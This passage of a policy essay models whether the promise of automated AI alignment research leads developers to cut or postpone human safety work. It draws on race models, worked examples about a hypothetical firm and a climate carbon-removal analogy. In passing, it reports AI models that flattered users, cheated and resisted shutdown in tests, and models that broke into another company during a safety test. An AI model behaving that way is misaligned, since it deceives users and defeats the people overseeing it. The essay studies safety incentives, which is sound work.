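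His reasoning applies equally to a developer that is unsure whether automated help will arrive. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will do ten times as much safety work as people do, and a 20% chance that it will do none. By Cotton-Barratt's rule, an extra hour of human work is worth eleven times as much if AI does none, because the total is one-eleventh the size. About 73% of the value of present work therefore comes from that 20% chance. This is the main weakness in the argument from price, which relies on the expected number of hours, even though nearly all of them come in the scenario where an extra hour is worth least.

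In his more recent essay, Ord also rejects waiting until the deadline is clear, since only the bluntest responses would remain by then. His 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for an early arrival, but thinks people already working on AI risk may have put too much emphasis on it. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at early AI has special advantages, such as being more concrete and more neglected, but still argued for a balanced portfolio. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note by the research organisation Forethought, separates the probability of each arrival date from the effect resources would have if AI arrived then, and questions whether that effect is greater when AI comes soon.

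### Newer calculations

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the choice Cotra raised for funders between spending now and saving for later. In the model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety. Each year it spends some on research and some on gaining influence over AI development, and invests the rest. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, before levelling off.

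In most cases, the best plan was to spend between 5% and 35% of the capital each year, while actual spending was at most about 3%. The best rate depended heavily on the arrival date. If safety was hard, it was about 35% a year for a median arrival date of 2030, but only about 8% for 2040.

Cook and Corlouer also tried adding a "fire alarm", a period shortly before the arrival of AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend quickly. The alarm raised the best level of spending beforehand, even though it also gave the funder a reason to save. They describe this result as "perhaps unexpected". A likely reason is the S-shaped curve, since a late burst of spending does most good if earlier work has already brought the funder to the steep part. The model shows that a good opportunity later need not be a reason to do less now, although it predates cheap AI researchers and Cook and Corlouer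 say it handles research paid for by others poorly.

Two papers by the economist Li Gan model the final stage of AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan starts from a 75% chance of losing control of AI in that period, a figure from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the model, a laboratory can stop capability research once, for 12 months, and give the freed computing power to safety, and Gan asks when it should do so.

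Two things could favour a later pause. Better AI may make safety research more productive, and early findings may lose their value as the models change. These are the main arguments for waiting, so the results are a useful test of them:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful by the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
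|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both conditions hold, and even then it gains just three percentage points. While the laboratory waits for better tools, it keeps building more dangerous models with less protection. The case for waiting would be stronger if productivity rose more, and an automated workforce might well more than triple it.

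*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) indicates roughly how large the rise would have to be. In the paper, the laboratory does extra safety research with computing power that would otherwise serve customers. If it keeps safety's share of computing power at about 15%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it starts with more than a third and then cuts back, the chance falls to 51% with the same loss to customers. Starting high works better because knowledge gained early protects more of what follows, and customers lose less early on, when the models are weaker and computing power is scarcer.

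The best plan shifts towards safety over time, relative to customers, only if the productivity of safety research rises more than 3.16-fold over the period, and even that may not be enough. The result also depends on the debatable assumptions that the danger ends when the most capable AI arrives and that progress in safety depends on its share of computing power, not the amount. Gan's figures come from judgements about risk, so the direction of the results is more informative than the percentages.

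### A model of present and later work

An illustrative model with invented numbers can separate the justified part of a postponement from the excess. Suppose that Northgate needs R = 100 units of safety work before it builds a dangerous system. It does x units now. With probability p, AI later does A = 40 units, and otherwise it does none. Northgate chooses x to minimise

(c/2)x² + (k/2)E[(R − x − A)²]

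where E[ ] stands for the average over the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the cost of present work, which rises faster and faster because Northgate hires the most suitable people first. The second is the harm from falling short, which also grows with the square of the shortfall. Let c = 4 and k = 1.

One more unit of present work costs an extra cx. It reduces the expected harm by k times the expected shortfall, which is R − x − 40p. Northgate should stop where the cost and the benefit are equal:

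cx = k(R − x − 40p)

x = k(R − 40p)/(c + k) = (100 − 40p)/5

Northgate does 20 units of work if there is no chance of help, 16 if the chance is 50%, and 12.8 if it is 90%. Present work is so expensive in this example that Northgate accepts a large shortfall in every case.

Now suppose the true chance is 50% but the directors believe it is 90%. Then E₀ is 20, E* is 16, and E₁, what Northgate actually does, is 12.8. Crowding out is therefore 7.2 units, of which 4 are justified and 3.2 are excess.

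Later work is a pure substitute for present work here, since a unit of either reduces the shortfall by the same amount. Even so, each expected unit of later help displaces only a fifth of a unit of present work, because k/(c + k) = 1/5. If the chance of help is 50% and Northgate believes it is 50%, Northgate does 4 fewer units of work now and expects 20 units of help later. This is a reasonable gamble, even though Northgate will have done 16 units instead of 20 if the help fails.

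### When later work builds on present work

Suppose instead that AI can only extend what people have already done. People write the tests and check the first agents, and the agents then do twice as much work as people did, so that A = 2x with probability p. If the help comes, the total is 3x and each unit of present work counts three times. The balance of cost and benefit becomes

cx = k[3p(R − 3x) + (1 − p)(R − x)]

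x = kR(1 + 2p)/(c + k(1 + 8p)) = 100(1 + 2p)/(5 + 8p)

Northgate now does 20 units with no chance of help, 22.2 with a 50% chance and about 23.0 with a 90% chance, so expecting help raises its present effort. If the directors believe the chance is 90% when it is actually 50%, they do slightly too much.

The reason is easiest to see at x = 20, where the expected later work is 40 units in both versions. That work would cut the shortfall from 80 to 40, which halves the value of reducing it by one more unit. If the later work comes regardless, an extra unit of present work reduces the shortfall by one, so its benefit falls from 80 to 40 and Northgate does less. If the later work depends on present work, an extra unit reduces the shortfall by three, so its benefit rises from 80 to 120 and Northgate does more.

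The change of sign is fairly fragile. If AI multiplied present work by more, the help could bring the total so close to 100 that little remained to do. In general, if A = mx, the expectation raises present effort only when m is less than c/k − 1, which is 3 with these numbers. At m = 4 it lowers effort again:

| Chance of later help | 40 units whatever Northgate does | Twice present work | Four times present work |
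|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 16 | 22.2 | 17.6 |
| 90% | 12.8 | 23.0 | 17.3 |

So later work that depends on present work complements it only if it also leaves enough of the problem unsolved to make extra present work worth more than before. In a real laboratory, AI would probably have mixed effects, replacing people at routine experiments but making a good test of its results more valuable. Northgate might then be right to cut one team and enlarge another. How far alignment research fits this pattern is an empirical question.

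### What the assumptions do

Assuming that harm rises with the square of the shortfall may understate delivery risk. In the version with a fixed 40 units, only the expected amount of help affects Northgate's choice, so a 50% chance of 40 units has the same effect as a guaranteed 20. Many people would want more protection against the gamble. If harm rose with the cube of the shortfall, scaled so that Northgate still did 20 units with no help, it would do 14.6 units when facing the gamble and 13.7 when sure of 20 units of help.

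Mistakes about the chance of AI help also matter little when harm is squared. Believing in a 90% chance when the truth is 50% raises Northgate's expected total of cost and harm by less than 1%. Suppose instead that any total short of 100 units leads to a disaster that costs 30,000 on the same scale. Northgate can do all 100 units itself for 20,000, or do 60 for 7,200 and rely on AI for the other 40. With a 50% chance of help, relying on AI has an expected cost of 22,200, so Northgate does all the work itself, just as it would if it expected no help. Directors who believe in a 90% chance put the expected cost of relying on AI at 10,200, so they cut the work to 60 units. The true chance justifies none of that 40-unit cut, and the mistake raises the true expected cost by 11%.

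Nobody knows R for real AI systems, either. Cotton-Barratt's assumption about unknown difficulty would replace the squared shortfall with a benefit that grows with the logarithm of total work. I scaled this benefit so that Northgate still does 20 units when it expects no help. If later work is a fixed 40 units, Northgate does 16.0 units at a 50% chance of help and 10.8 at a 90% chance, so the excess from the same mistaken belief rises from 3.2 to 5.2. But if later work is twice present work, Northgate does 20 units whatever the chance of help, because tripling the total adds the same amount to the chance of success at any level of present work. The rise in effort from 20 to 23 therefore depends on assuming a known target and a squared shortfall.

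The AI progress that brings the help might also raise R. Suppose powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and if it arrives, it does 40 units of safety work and raises R by 50. Northgate would then do 21 units, one more than if it expected no powerful AI. That comparison hides the effect of the promised help. Northgate would have done 25 units if it had expected the danger without the help, so the promise still crowds out 4.

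Finally, Northgate is the only decision maker in the model, and it bears both the cost of the work and all the harm from a shortfall. A developer with rivals, or one whose failures would mostly harm other people, could do too little safety work even if it correctly judged the chance of help from later AI.

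## Why competing developers may postpone too much

A real developer bears only part of the harm its failures cause. It may also find rivals close behind when the time comes for its planned turn to safety.

### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose that half the harm from a shortfall in safety work falls on people outside Northgate, and that its directors ignore that half. In the basic model, the weight on harm, k, then drops from 1 to 0.5. Present work costs the same as before, and AI still does 40 of the 100 units needed with probability p:

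x = 0.5(100 − 40p)/(4 + 0.5) = (100 − 40p)/9

| Units of present work | No help expected | 50% chance of help |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate counts all the harm | 20 | 16 |
| Northgate counts half the harm | 11.1 | 8.9 |

Present work falls by 11.1 units between the top left and the bottom right of the table, mostly because of the harm Northgate ignores. Making the directors pay for all the harm would restore 7.1 units, while convincing them that AI will never do alignment research would restore only 2.2.

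The 2.2 units still matter. At a 50% chance of help, a planner who counted all the harm would do 16 units, and Northgate was already doing less than that before it heard about the help. Its forecast is right, but for everyone affected, the entire further cut is too much. A postponement that would be sensible for such a planner can be a loss when a developer was already doing too little.

A developer may also release an unsafe system because outsiders would bear much of the harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose a new system would bring benefits worth 30, of which Northgate keeps 10, and a disaster would cost 200, of which Northgate bears 20. Northgate gains from a release if the chance of disaster is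 below 50%, but society gains only if it is below 15%. An improvement that cuts the chance from 60% to 40% therefore leads Northgate to release a system it would have held back, with an expected harm of 80. Northgate could also release the system without any improvement if its directors come to believe a promise that AI will repair the faults after release.

### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a competition between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

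A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the version in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

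s = μ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that compete to build AI first and can gain ground by skimping on safety. Each team chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and the chance of disaster is 1 − s for the winning team's choice of s. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses s = μ/(ne), capped at 1. Here n is the number of teams, μ is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety, and e is enmity, which runs from 0 (a rival's safe win is as good as one's own) to 1 (it is as bad as a disaster). When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 take full precautions, since losing is no longer bad enough to justify the risk.

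Disaster is more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. For the two teams with an enmity of 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%, because a team with a narrow lead can take few precautions without falling behind.

### Adding a promised remedy

The teams in this model get no second chance. A simple way to add one is to suppose that, whichever team wins, later AI repairs a faulty system in time with probability q. The chance of a good outcome is then s + (1 − s)q. A cut of ε in precautions now costs a team only ε(1 − q)/n, and winning is worth e times the chance of a good outcome. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

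chance of a good outcome = (1 − q)μ/(en)

as long as the teams still take some precautions. This chance falls as q rises, so a remedy that really works can make disaster more likely. If q is 20%, each cut in precautions is a fifth less dangerous, and the teams go on cutting until the prize, which is worthless after a disaster, has also lost a fifth of its expected value. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1:

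| Chance of repair the teams expect | Safety level they choose | Chance of disaster if they are right | Chance of disaster if no repair is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 60% | 75% |
| 33% | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 60% | 0 | 40% | 100% |

A very good remedy helps despite the teams' response, because they cannot take fewer than zero precautions. A false promise only does harm.

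A team without rivals would take full precautions at every value of q in the table, since it has nothing to gain by cutting them. The promise of later help reduces safety here only because there is a race, and it makes the race worse. Removing either the competition or the expectation of later help might restore some of the same safety work, so it can be misleading to divide a real shortfall into a part caused by each.

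### When better safety techniques invite more risk

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a related model that Robert Trager and four co-authors developed. In the model, each level of safety limits the performance a developer can reach. A breakthrough in alignment makes systems safer at any given level of performance. Developers can keep the added safety or build a more capable, riskier system than they would have dared to build before. Competition strengthens this risk compensation, which in some cases cancels the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

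Once developers are already pushing performance about as far as they can, they can no longer offset a safety advance by taking more risk, so any improvement in safety reduces the danger. A small advance may therefore do the most good among reckless developers and the least among moderately careful ones. Modeling Cooperation notes that an advance can even raise total risk, but only under assumptions that are highly unlikely to hold. The rise from 50% to 60% in the table above also depends on strong assumptions, including that the remedy works equally well for every team, however careless. Losing part of the benefit is more plausible than an increase in total risk.

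In Trager's model, the safety breakthrough has already happened and everyone knows about it. If developers expected a promised breakthrough and acted on it early, they would move to riskier systems first and get the safety improvement later, if at all.

This effect can occur even without rivals. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post, models a single laboratory whose chance of avoiding catastrophe depends on the ratio of its AI's capabilities to the safety work that others have done. In the simplest case, the laboratory responds to a doubling of safety work by doubling capabilities, and the chance of survival stays at 37%. If the laboratory thinks life without AI is better than a catastrophe, as most people do, more safety work lowers the chance of survival, because the laboratory builds things it would otherwise have left alone. Both results assume that more capable AI keeps bringing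 large gains. In aviation, such gains eventually ran out. Early safety improvements probably led to more crashes, because people began to fly, but later ones made each flight safer, since flying recklessly would offer passengers very little.

The post uses "crowding out" to mean that a laboratory does less safety work because others do more, and "risk compensation" to mean that it builds more capable AI in response. The difference matters for measurement, because a developer that expects AI to solve alignment could keep all its safety researchers and build faster, and a count of its safety staff would show no change.

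One reader replied that developers were not holding back much, so safety work had little restraint to undo. The author agreed that this was mostly true but thought it could well change. That has begun to change, as OpenAI's two-week training pause in July 2026 and its later restrictions on Astra show. Safety concerns now limit what one leading developer builds, and the promise of a later remedy could weaken that restraint.

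### Waiting for safety, or racing ahead of it

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that choose in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Waiting would become more attractive if the states expected AI to teach them how to build a safe version, but less attractive if they expected it to repair systems already in use. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the two players in a race also learn about safety over time, at a fixed rate that the promise of automated research would raise.

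Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that a state that is behind, but not hopelessly so, will cut corners to catch up if it regards its rival as a serious enemy. Similarly, in the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done.

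Two economic models from autumn 2026 give conflicting predictions about the effect of faster safety progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing through the dangerous period covered in Gan's earlier papers, from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Each laboratory uses half its computing power for capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint gains, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

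Part of this gap exists because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, and part because the laboratories compete to arrive first. The two causes multiply, since a laboratory that counts a third of the danger in effect gives three times the weight to every advantage of speed. Competition therefore explains either 91% or 39% of the gap in risk, depending on which cause Gan removes first. Those shares fall to 69% and 20% if full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at a speed he had chosen, so the shares illustrate a mechanism and do not measure a real industry.

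In the model, a promise of automated alignment research would be represented as an increase in the productivity of safety research. A 25% increase would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same speed. But they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66%. They also lose about a quarter to a third of the benefit when the productivity increase is larger.

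Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the opposite response. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a steady rate that neither controls. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed what is safe, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If this risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can restrain themselves without a government requiring it. If the risk is in between, either outcome can last.

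In this model, the faster safety progresses, the less profit firms give up by holding back. Suppose that full-speed development would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year. If safety advances at half that speed, keeping to its pace lowers the firms' profit growth by five percentage points. They then do better by staying safe together than by racing together if racing carries an effective risk of disaster of at least 5% a year. If safety advances at 80% of full speed, a risk of 2% is enough. For restraint to hold, each firm must also have no reason to break away alone, and racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progress is almost as fast as development.

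The two models give different results because safety research helps in a different way in each. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises a boundary below which there is no danger, so firms can grow as the boundary rises. In Gan's model, it makes every level of capability somewhat less dangerous, which weakens laboratories' reason to slow down. Automated alignment research might do either. If it produced a reliable test of whether a system is safe, the effect would be more like raising the boundary, but a training method that made deception a bit rarer would be more like the reduction in danger in Gan's model.

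Both models hold the developers' own safety effort fixed, so they can show whether a promise changes how fast developers move, but not whether it changes how many interpretability researchers they employ. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and finds that each firm puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. Competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci) finds that firms sometimes delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. A developer might put off safety research for the same reason, hoping to use what others discover.

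### Will a company switch to safety when the time comes?

All of these calculations take for granted that if AI can do alignment research, developers will use it for that. A forum post, *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, doubts this, and its argument has three premises:

1. AI companies already employ many researchers of human ability, namely people, and give only a small minority of them alignment work.
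2. They explain this by the need to stay competitive, and when the first company has human-level AI, the second will be a few months behind at most.
3. A company that faces the same pressure will divide its AI workers much as it divides its human ones.

So most of the new labour will go into making AI more capable, and the leading company will keep saying that it would lose its lead by switching to safety work, until it is too late to switch.

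The argument does not require anyone to lie. Suppose Northgate and one rival have both promised to move their AI researchers to safety for six months once those researchers are good enough. The winner of the race gets a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. If both switch or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one switches, its chance drops to 25%. With moderate danger, the chance of avoiding disaster is 90% if both switch, 80% if one does and 70% if neither does. With severe danger, the figures are 90%, 55% and 20%. Northgate's expected gains are then:

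| Northgate's choice | Moderate danger, rival switches | Moderate danger, rival continues | Severe danger, rival switches | Severe danger, rival continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to safety | 45 | 20 | 45 | 13.8 |
| Continue | 60 | 35 | 41.3 | 10 |

When the danger is moderate, Northgate and its rival each do better by continuing, whether or not the other switches. So both continue, and each gets 35. If both had switched, each would have got 45. Each may have made its promise in good faith, imagining that both would switch.

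Companies will change course as the danger becomes plainer only if that danger is very great and one company's restraint reduces it a lot. People who expect them to change course usually argue that today's models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but human-level AI will be close to it. The severe case in the table, where Northgate does better by switching whatever its rival does, supports this view, as does Fudenberg and Koh's finding that high risk rules out racing. But in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms may race even when they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

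The evidence from 2026 is mixed, but so far more obvious danger has had a clearer effect on what executives say than on how much time they give their testers. In September, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Leaders of competing companies probably would not have said this if they saw no danger. But in July, a week after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test, some testers said they had far less time than before to study new models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

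The forum post answers the same reply by saying that a company that intends to put safety first later should prove it by doing so now. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book that opposes the current way of building AI, makes a stronger accusation. Developers once said they needed to build AI to study alignment. Existing models have since flattered users, cheated and resisted shutdown in tests, and nobody fully understands why, so researchers already have decades of work. The page infers that companies that keep pushing were never building AI just for the sake of alignment. This doesn't necessarily follow. As the table shows, a company that sincerely wanted to stop might continue because its rival would. Its motive makes little difference, though, to anyone relying on its promise to put safety first later.

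Another reply is that the third premise is true but doesn't matter. Suppose Northgate gives 5% of its resources to alignment today and still gives 5% when AI does the work. If it has 2,000 researchers now and later has the equivalent of 100,000, its alignment workforce grows from 100 to 5,000. Alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable, but the labour available for it also grows.

This is the better of the two replies because it doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind. But it does require alignment work to speed up as much as capability work, which would also have grown fifty-fold. Some commenters expect alignment to gain more, because a shortage of computing power would hold back capability research first. Another commenter disagreed, citing an interpretability study in which Anthropic's researchers estimated that finding all of a model's features, the concepts it represents internally,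 would take much more computing power than training the model had. Bowkis and colleagues' point about tasks with no clear criterion of success also weakens the reply, because AI will probably learn to improve capabilities, where success is clearly scored, before it masters such tasks. A constant 5% might be enough for routine alignment research but far too little for the parts that AI learns to do last.

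### What would make the promise credible

A promise is more believable if breaking it is impossible or expensive. The simplest way to achieve this is to set aside the resources in advance. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power was a step toward this, but the company kept control of the processors. A stronger pledge would give the processors, or the money to rent them, to a trustee who could release them only for safety research. This could still fail if the amount became trivial as the company grew, or if the trustee had no access to the company's best model, without which automated research would be poor.

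A law or contract might require every leading developer to give at least a fifth of its AI labour to safety once AI does most of its research. This binding minimum would grow with the company, but it would be hard to decide what counts as safety work. Guest and colleagues note that alignment work also makes products more useful, so a company could meet its quota with work it would have done for its customers anyway. Developers could also take the extra resources from activities other than capability research. In Gan's model, when every laboratory's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the laboratories take computing power from their customers and increase capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still falls from 75% to 54%, but the same safety share combined with a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4%. The model probably exaggerates how readily laboratories would give up serving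 customers, because they earn nothing from it in the meantime.

Binding only one company reduces risk much less than binding them all. If one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce capability research only from 50% to 35%, and risk falls 27% as much as it would if the rule bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may even speed up when one laboratory slows slightly, if the prize is small compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps.

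Outside checks could catch a company that breaks its word. Guest and colleagues suggest external auditors, and licences that let a regulator block a release. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and one of its four layers of control is an independent external auditor or evaluator. But the accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and as Gan notes, it does not limit the speed of development. Auditors also need to know about systems the company has not released, and they need time with the models, which testers say they are losing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals take longer to see a firm's internal progress, because the firm can build a bigger lead before they respond.

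This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' result that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses its precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives a team reason to take fewer precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and adjust their speed at any time, so a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. Openness is therefore more likely to help if developers can respond to what they learn, and if they share their current progress as well as how they ranked before the race.

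Agreements can also reduce the temptation. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies Armstrong and colleagues' model to a promise by the winner to share its gains. Sharing makes losing less painful, as does lower enmity, which was enough to make two teams take full precautions in the earlier example. However, the winner might be powerful enough to refuse to pay. *The IAEA Solution* proposes a pact that needs no outside enforcement, in which the trailing developer gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact holds only while both sides gain more from the exchange than from racing, which is less likely when the rewards for coming first are large.

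A developer that doubts its own future resolve can also do more of the safety work now. Later managers could ignore the finished research, but they could not move the hours already spent on it to another project. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will be able to do its 40 units of safety work, but only a 50% chance that Northgate will then assign it to the job, so the chance that AI actually helps is 40%. In the basic model, with all the harm counted, the right amount of present work is 16.8 units. Directors who consider only the 80% technical chance would do 13.6 units, and the 3.2-unit shortfall would be excess crowding out even though they had judged the technology correctly.

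## How promised carbon removal replaces emission cuts in climate models

In models of AI competition, the effect of promised help with alignment is hard to separate from the effect of the race. Climate models run with and without carbon removal avoid this problem because they usually minimise the total cost worldwide and leave out rivalry.

Researchers call these tools integrated assessment models. Carbon Brief's *How ‘integrated assessment models’ are used to study climate change* (2018) describes two broad kinds. Simple ones weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Complex ones link modules for the economy, energy, land use and the climate, and researchers often use them to find the cheapest way to meet a temperature goal. According to the IAM Consortium's *What are IAMs*, a carbon budget often stands in for that goal. In outline, the computer looks for the path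 that will

minimise the sum of costₜ / (1 + d)ᵗ

while the sum of (emissionsₜ − removalₜ) stays within the budget

Here t is the number of years from today, and d is the discount rate, which sets how much less a cost counts for each year it is delayed.

The carbon budget covers the whole century, so a tonne emitted in 2030 and removed in 2070 leaves the budget unchanged. Most complex models also leave out the economic damage from warming, so the tonne's 40 years in the air add no cost. Many have what modellers call perfect foresight, meaning that decisions in 2030 take account of the carbon removal machines available in 2070.

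### A tonne cut today and a tonne removed in 2070

Suppose that in 2026 a planner can prevent a tonne of emissions for $50, or allow it and pay $200 to remove it in 2070. The present cost of the removal is:

at 5% a year: 200 / 1.05⁴⁴ = 200 / 8.56 ≈ $23

at 2% a year: 200 / 1.02⁴⁴ = 200 / 2.39 ≈ $84

At a 5% discount rate, removing a tonne in 2070 costs less than half as much as cutting it now, so the cheapest path emits the tonne now. At 2%, the cut is cheaper, even though the removal machine and its price in 2070 are the same.

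Complex models typically use discount rates of about 5–6%, in line with market interest rates, while experts on long-term public decisions suggest 2–3%, according to Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*. For a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, they found that lowering the rate from 5% to 2% raised the starting carbon price needed from $21 to $55 a tonne. It also reduced the overshoot, the excess emissions that later removal has to reverse, from 46% of the budget to 16%.

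The discount rate has much less effect on overshoot when a model has few ways to remove carbon later. In the study's model runs, each extra percentage point on the discount rate raised the overshoot by 11.7% of the carbon budget when both machines and bioenergy were available to remove carbon, but by 1.6% when neither was.

### How much removal displaced

*Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant et al., 2021) measured how much promised carbon removal replaces emission cuts in a global model called TIAM-Grantham. The main runs had a budget of 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2018 to 2100, which gives about a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. Some runs allowed no carbon removal, while others allowed removal by new forests, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and power stations that burn plants and store the carbon dioxide underground.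 The table shows emissions in 2030, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

| Discount rate | With removal | Without removal | Cuts displaced in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.1 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| 3% | 24.2 | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| 5% | 28.6 | 12.1 | 16.5 |

A lower discount rate would shrink the effect but not end it. Even at a rate of 1%, removal displaces more than nine billion tonnes of emission cuts, because some removal is cheaper than the hardest cuts. At 5%, the scenario without removal adds 930 gigawatts of renewable power a year in the 2020s, compared with 330 in the scenario with it. Fossil fuels supply 37% of final energy in 2030 without removal and 65% with it.

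McLaren describes a scenario in which the EU cuts its emissions by 80% by 2050. When power stations that burn plants and store the carbon were added to the scenario, emissions from buildings fell by 36% instead of 87%, and emissions from industry fell by 65% instead of 78%. Almost 90% of the carbon removed replaced cuts elsewhere. More generally, *Negative emissions and international climate goals* (2019), a review of such scenarios, lists greater flexibility in the timing of climate policy among the common findings of dozens of studies.

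### If the removal may fail

The runs in the table treat removal as either certain or impossible, but the planner who can cut a tonne for $50 or remove it in 2070 for the equivalent of $23 may not know whether removal will work. If the only fallback that stays within the budget is an emergency cut in 2070 that costs $1,000, or $117 in present money at 5%, waiting has the lower expected cost only when the chance that removal fails is below about 28%. That limit falls as the emergency cut gets more expensive, and is about 5% if the cut costs $5,000.

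Grant ran the full model on the same principle. The planner had to choose a path to 2030 before learning whether removal worked. With a 20% chance of failure, the cheapest plan for 1.75°C cut 2030 emissions to about 12 billion tonnes, some 17 billion lower than when removal was certain. Grant and the co-authors wrote in a Carbon Brief guest article, *Emissions should fall ‘twice as fast’ in case negative emissions fail* (2021), that even a 10% chance of failure raised the cut by 2030 from 30% to 70%.

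The model also emits 12 billion tonnes in 2030 when removal is impossible, so a one-in-five risk of failure has about the same effect as certain failure. This is because the budget is an absolute limit. If the planner cuts slowly and removal then fails, the model can't meet the 1.75°C goal at any cost, so the cheapest plan must rule out that outcome however unlikely it is. Northgate was in a similar position when any shortfall in safety work meant disaster. Under a 2°C goal, the model can still meet the goal if removal fails, though at a high cost, so the response is weaker. The "twice as fast" figure applies to the stricter goal. Across the goals and attitudes to risk that Grant tested, a 20% chance of failure increased the cuts needed in 2030 by between 3 and 17 billion tonnes.

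Warming of 1.8°C is only somewhat worse than 1.75°C, which a fixed limit does not capture. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) replaced the limit with estimates of damage. They assembled 100 models from published parts, worked out the best policy for each, and tried every policy in every model. Measured against the best policy, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much did, on average, four times as much harm as emitting the same amount too little. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss reached zero emissions in 2050, nearly 30 years before the one that did best on average. The study covers uncertainty about economic growth and climate damage, not carbon removal, so it supports early cuts as insurance but does not test Grant's gamble.

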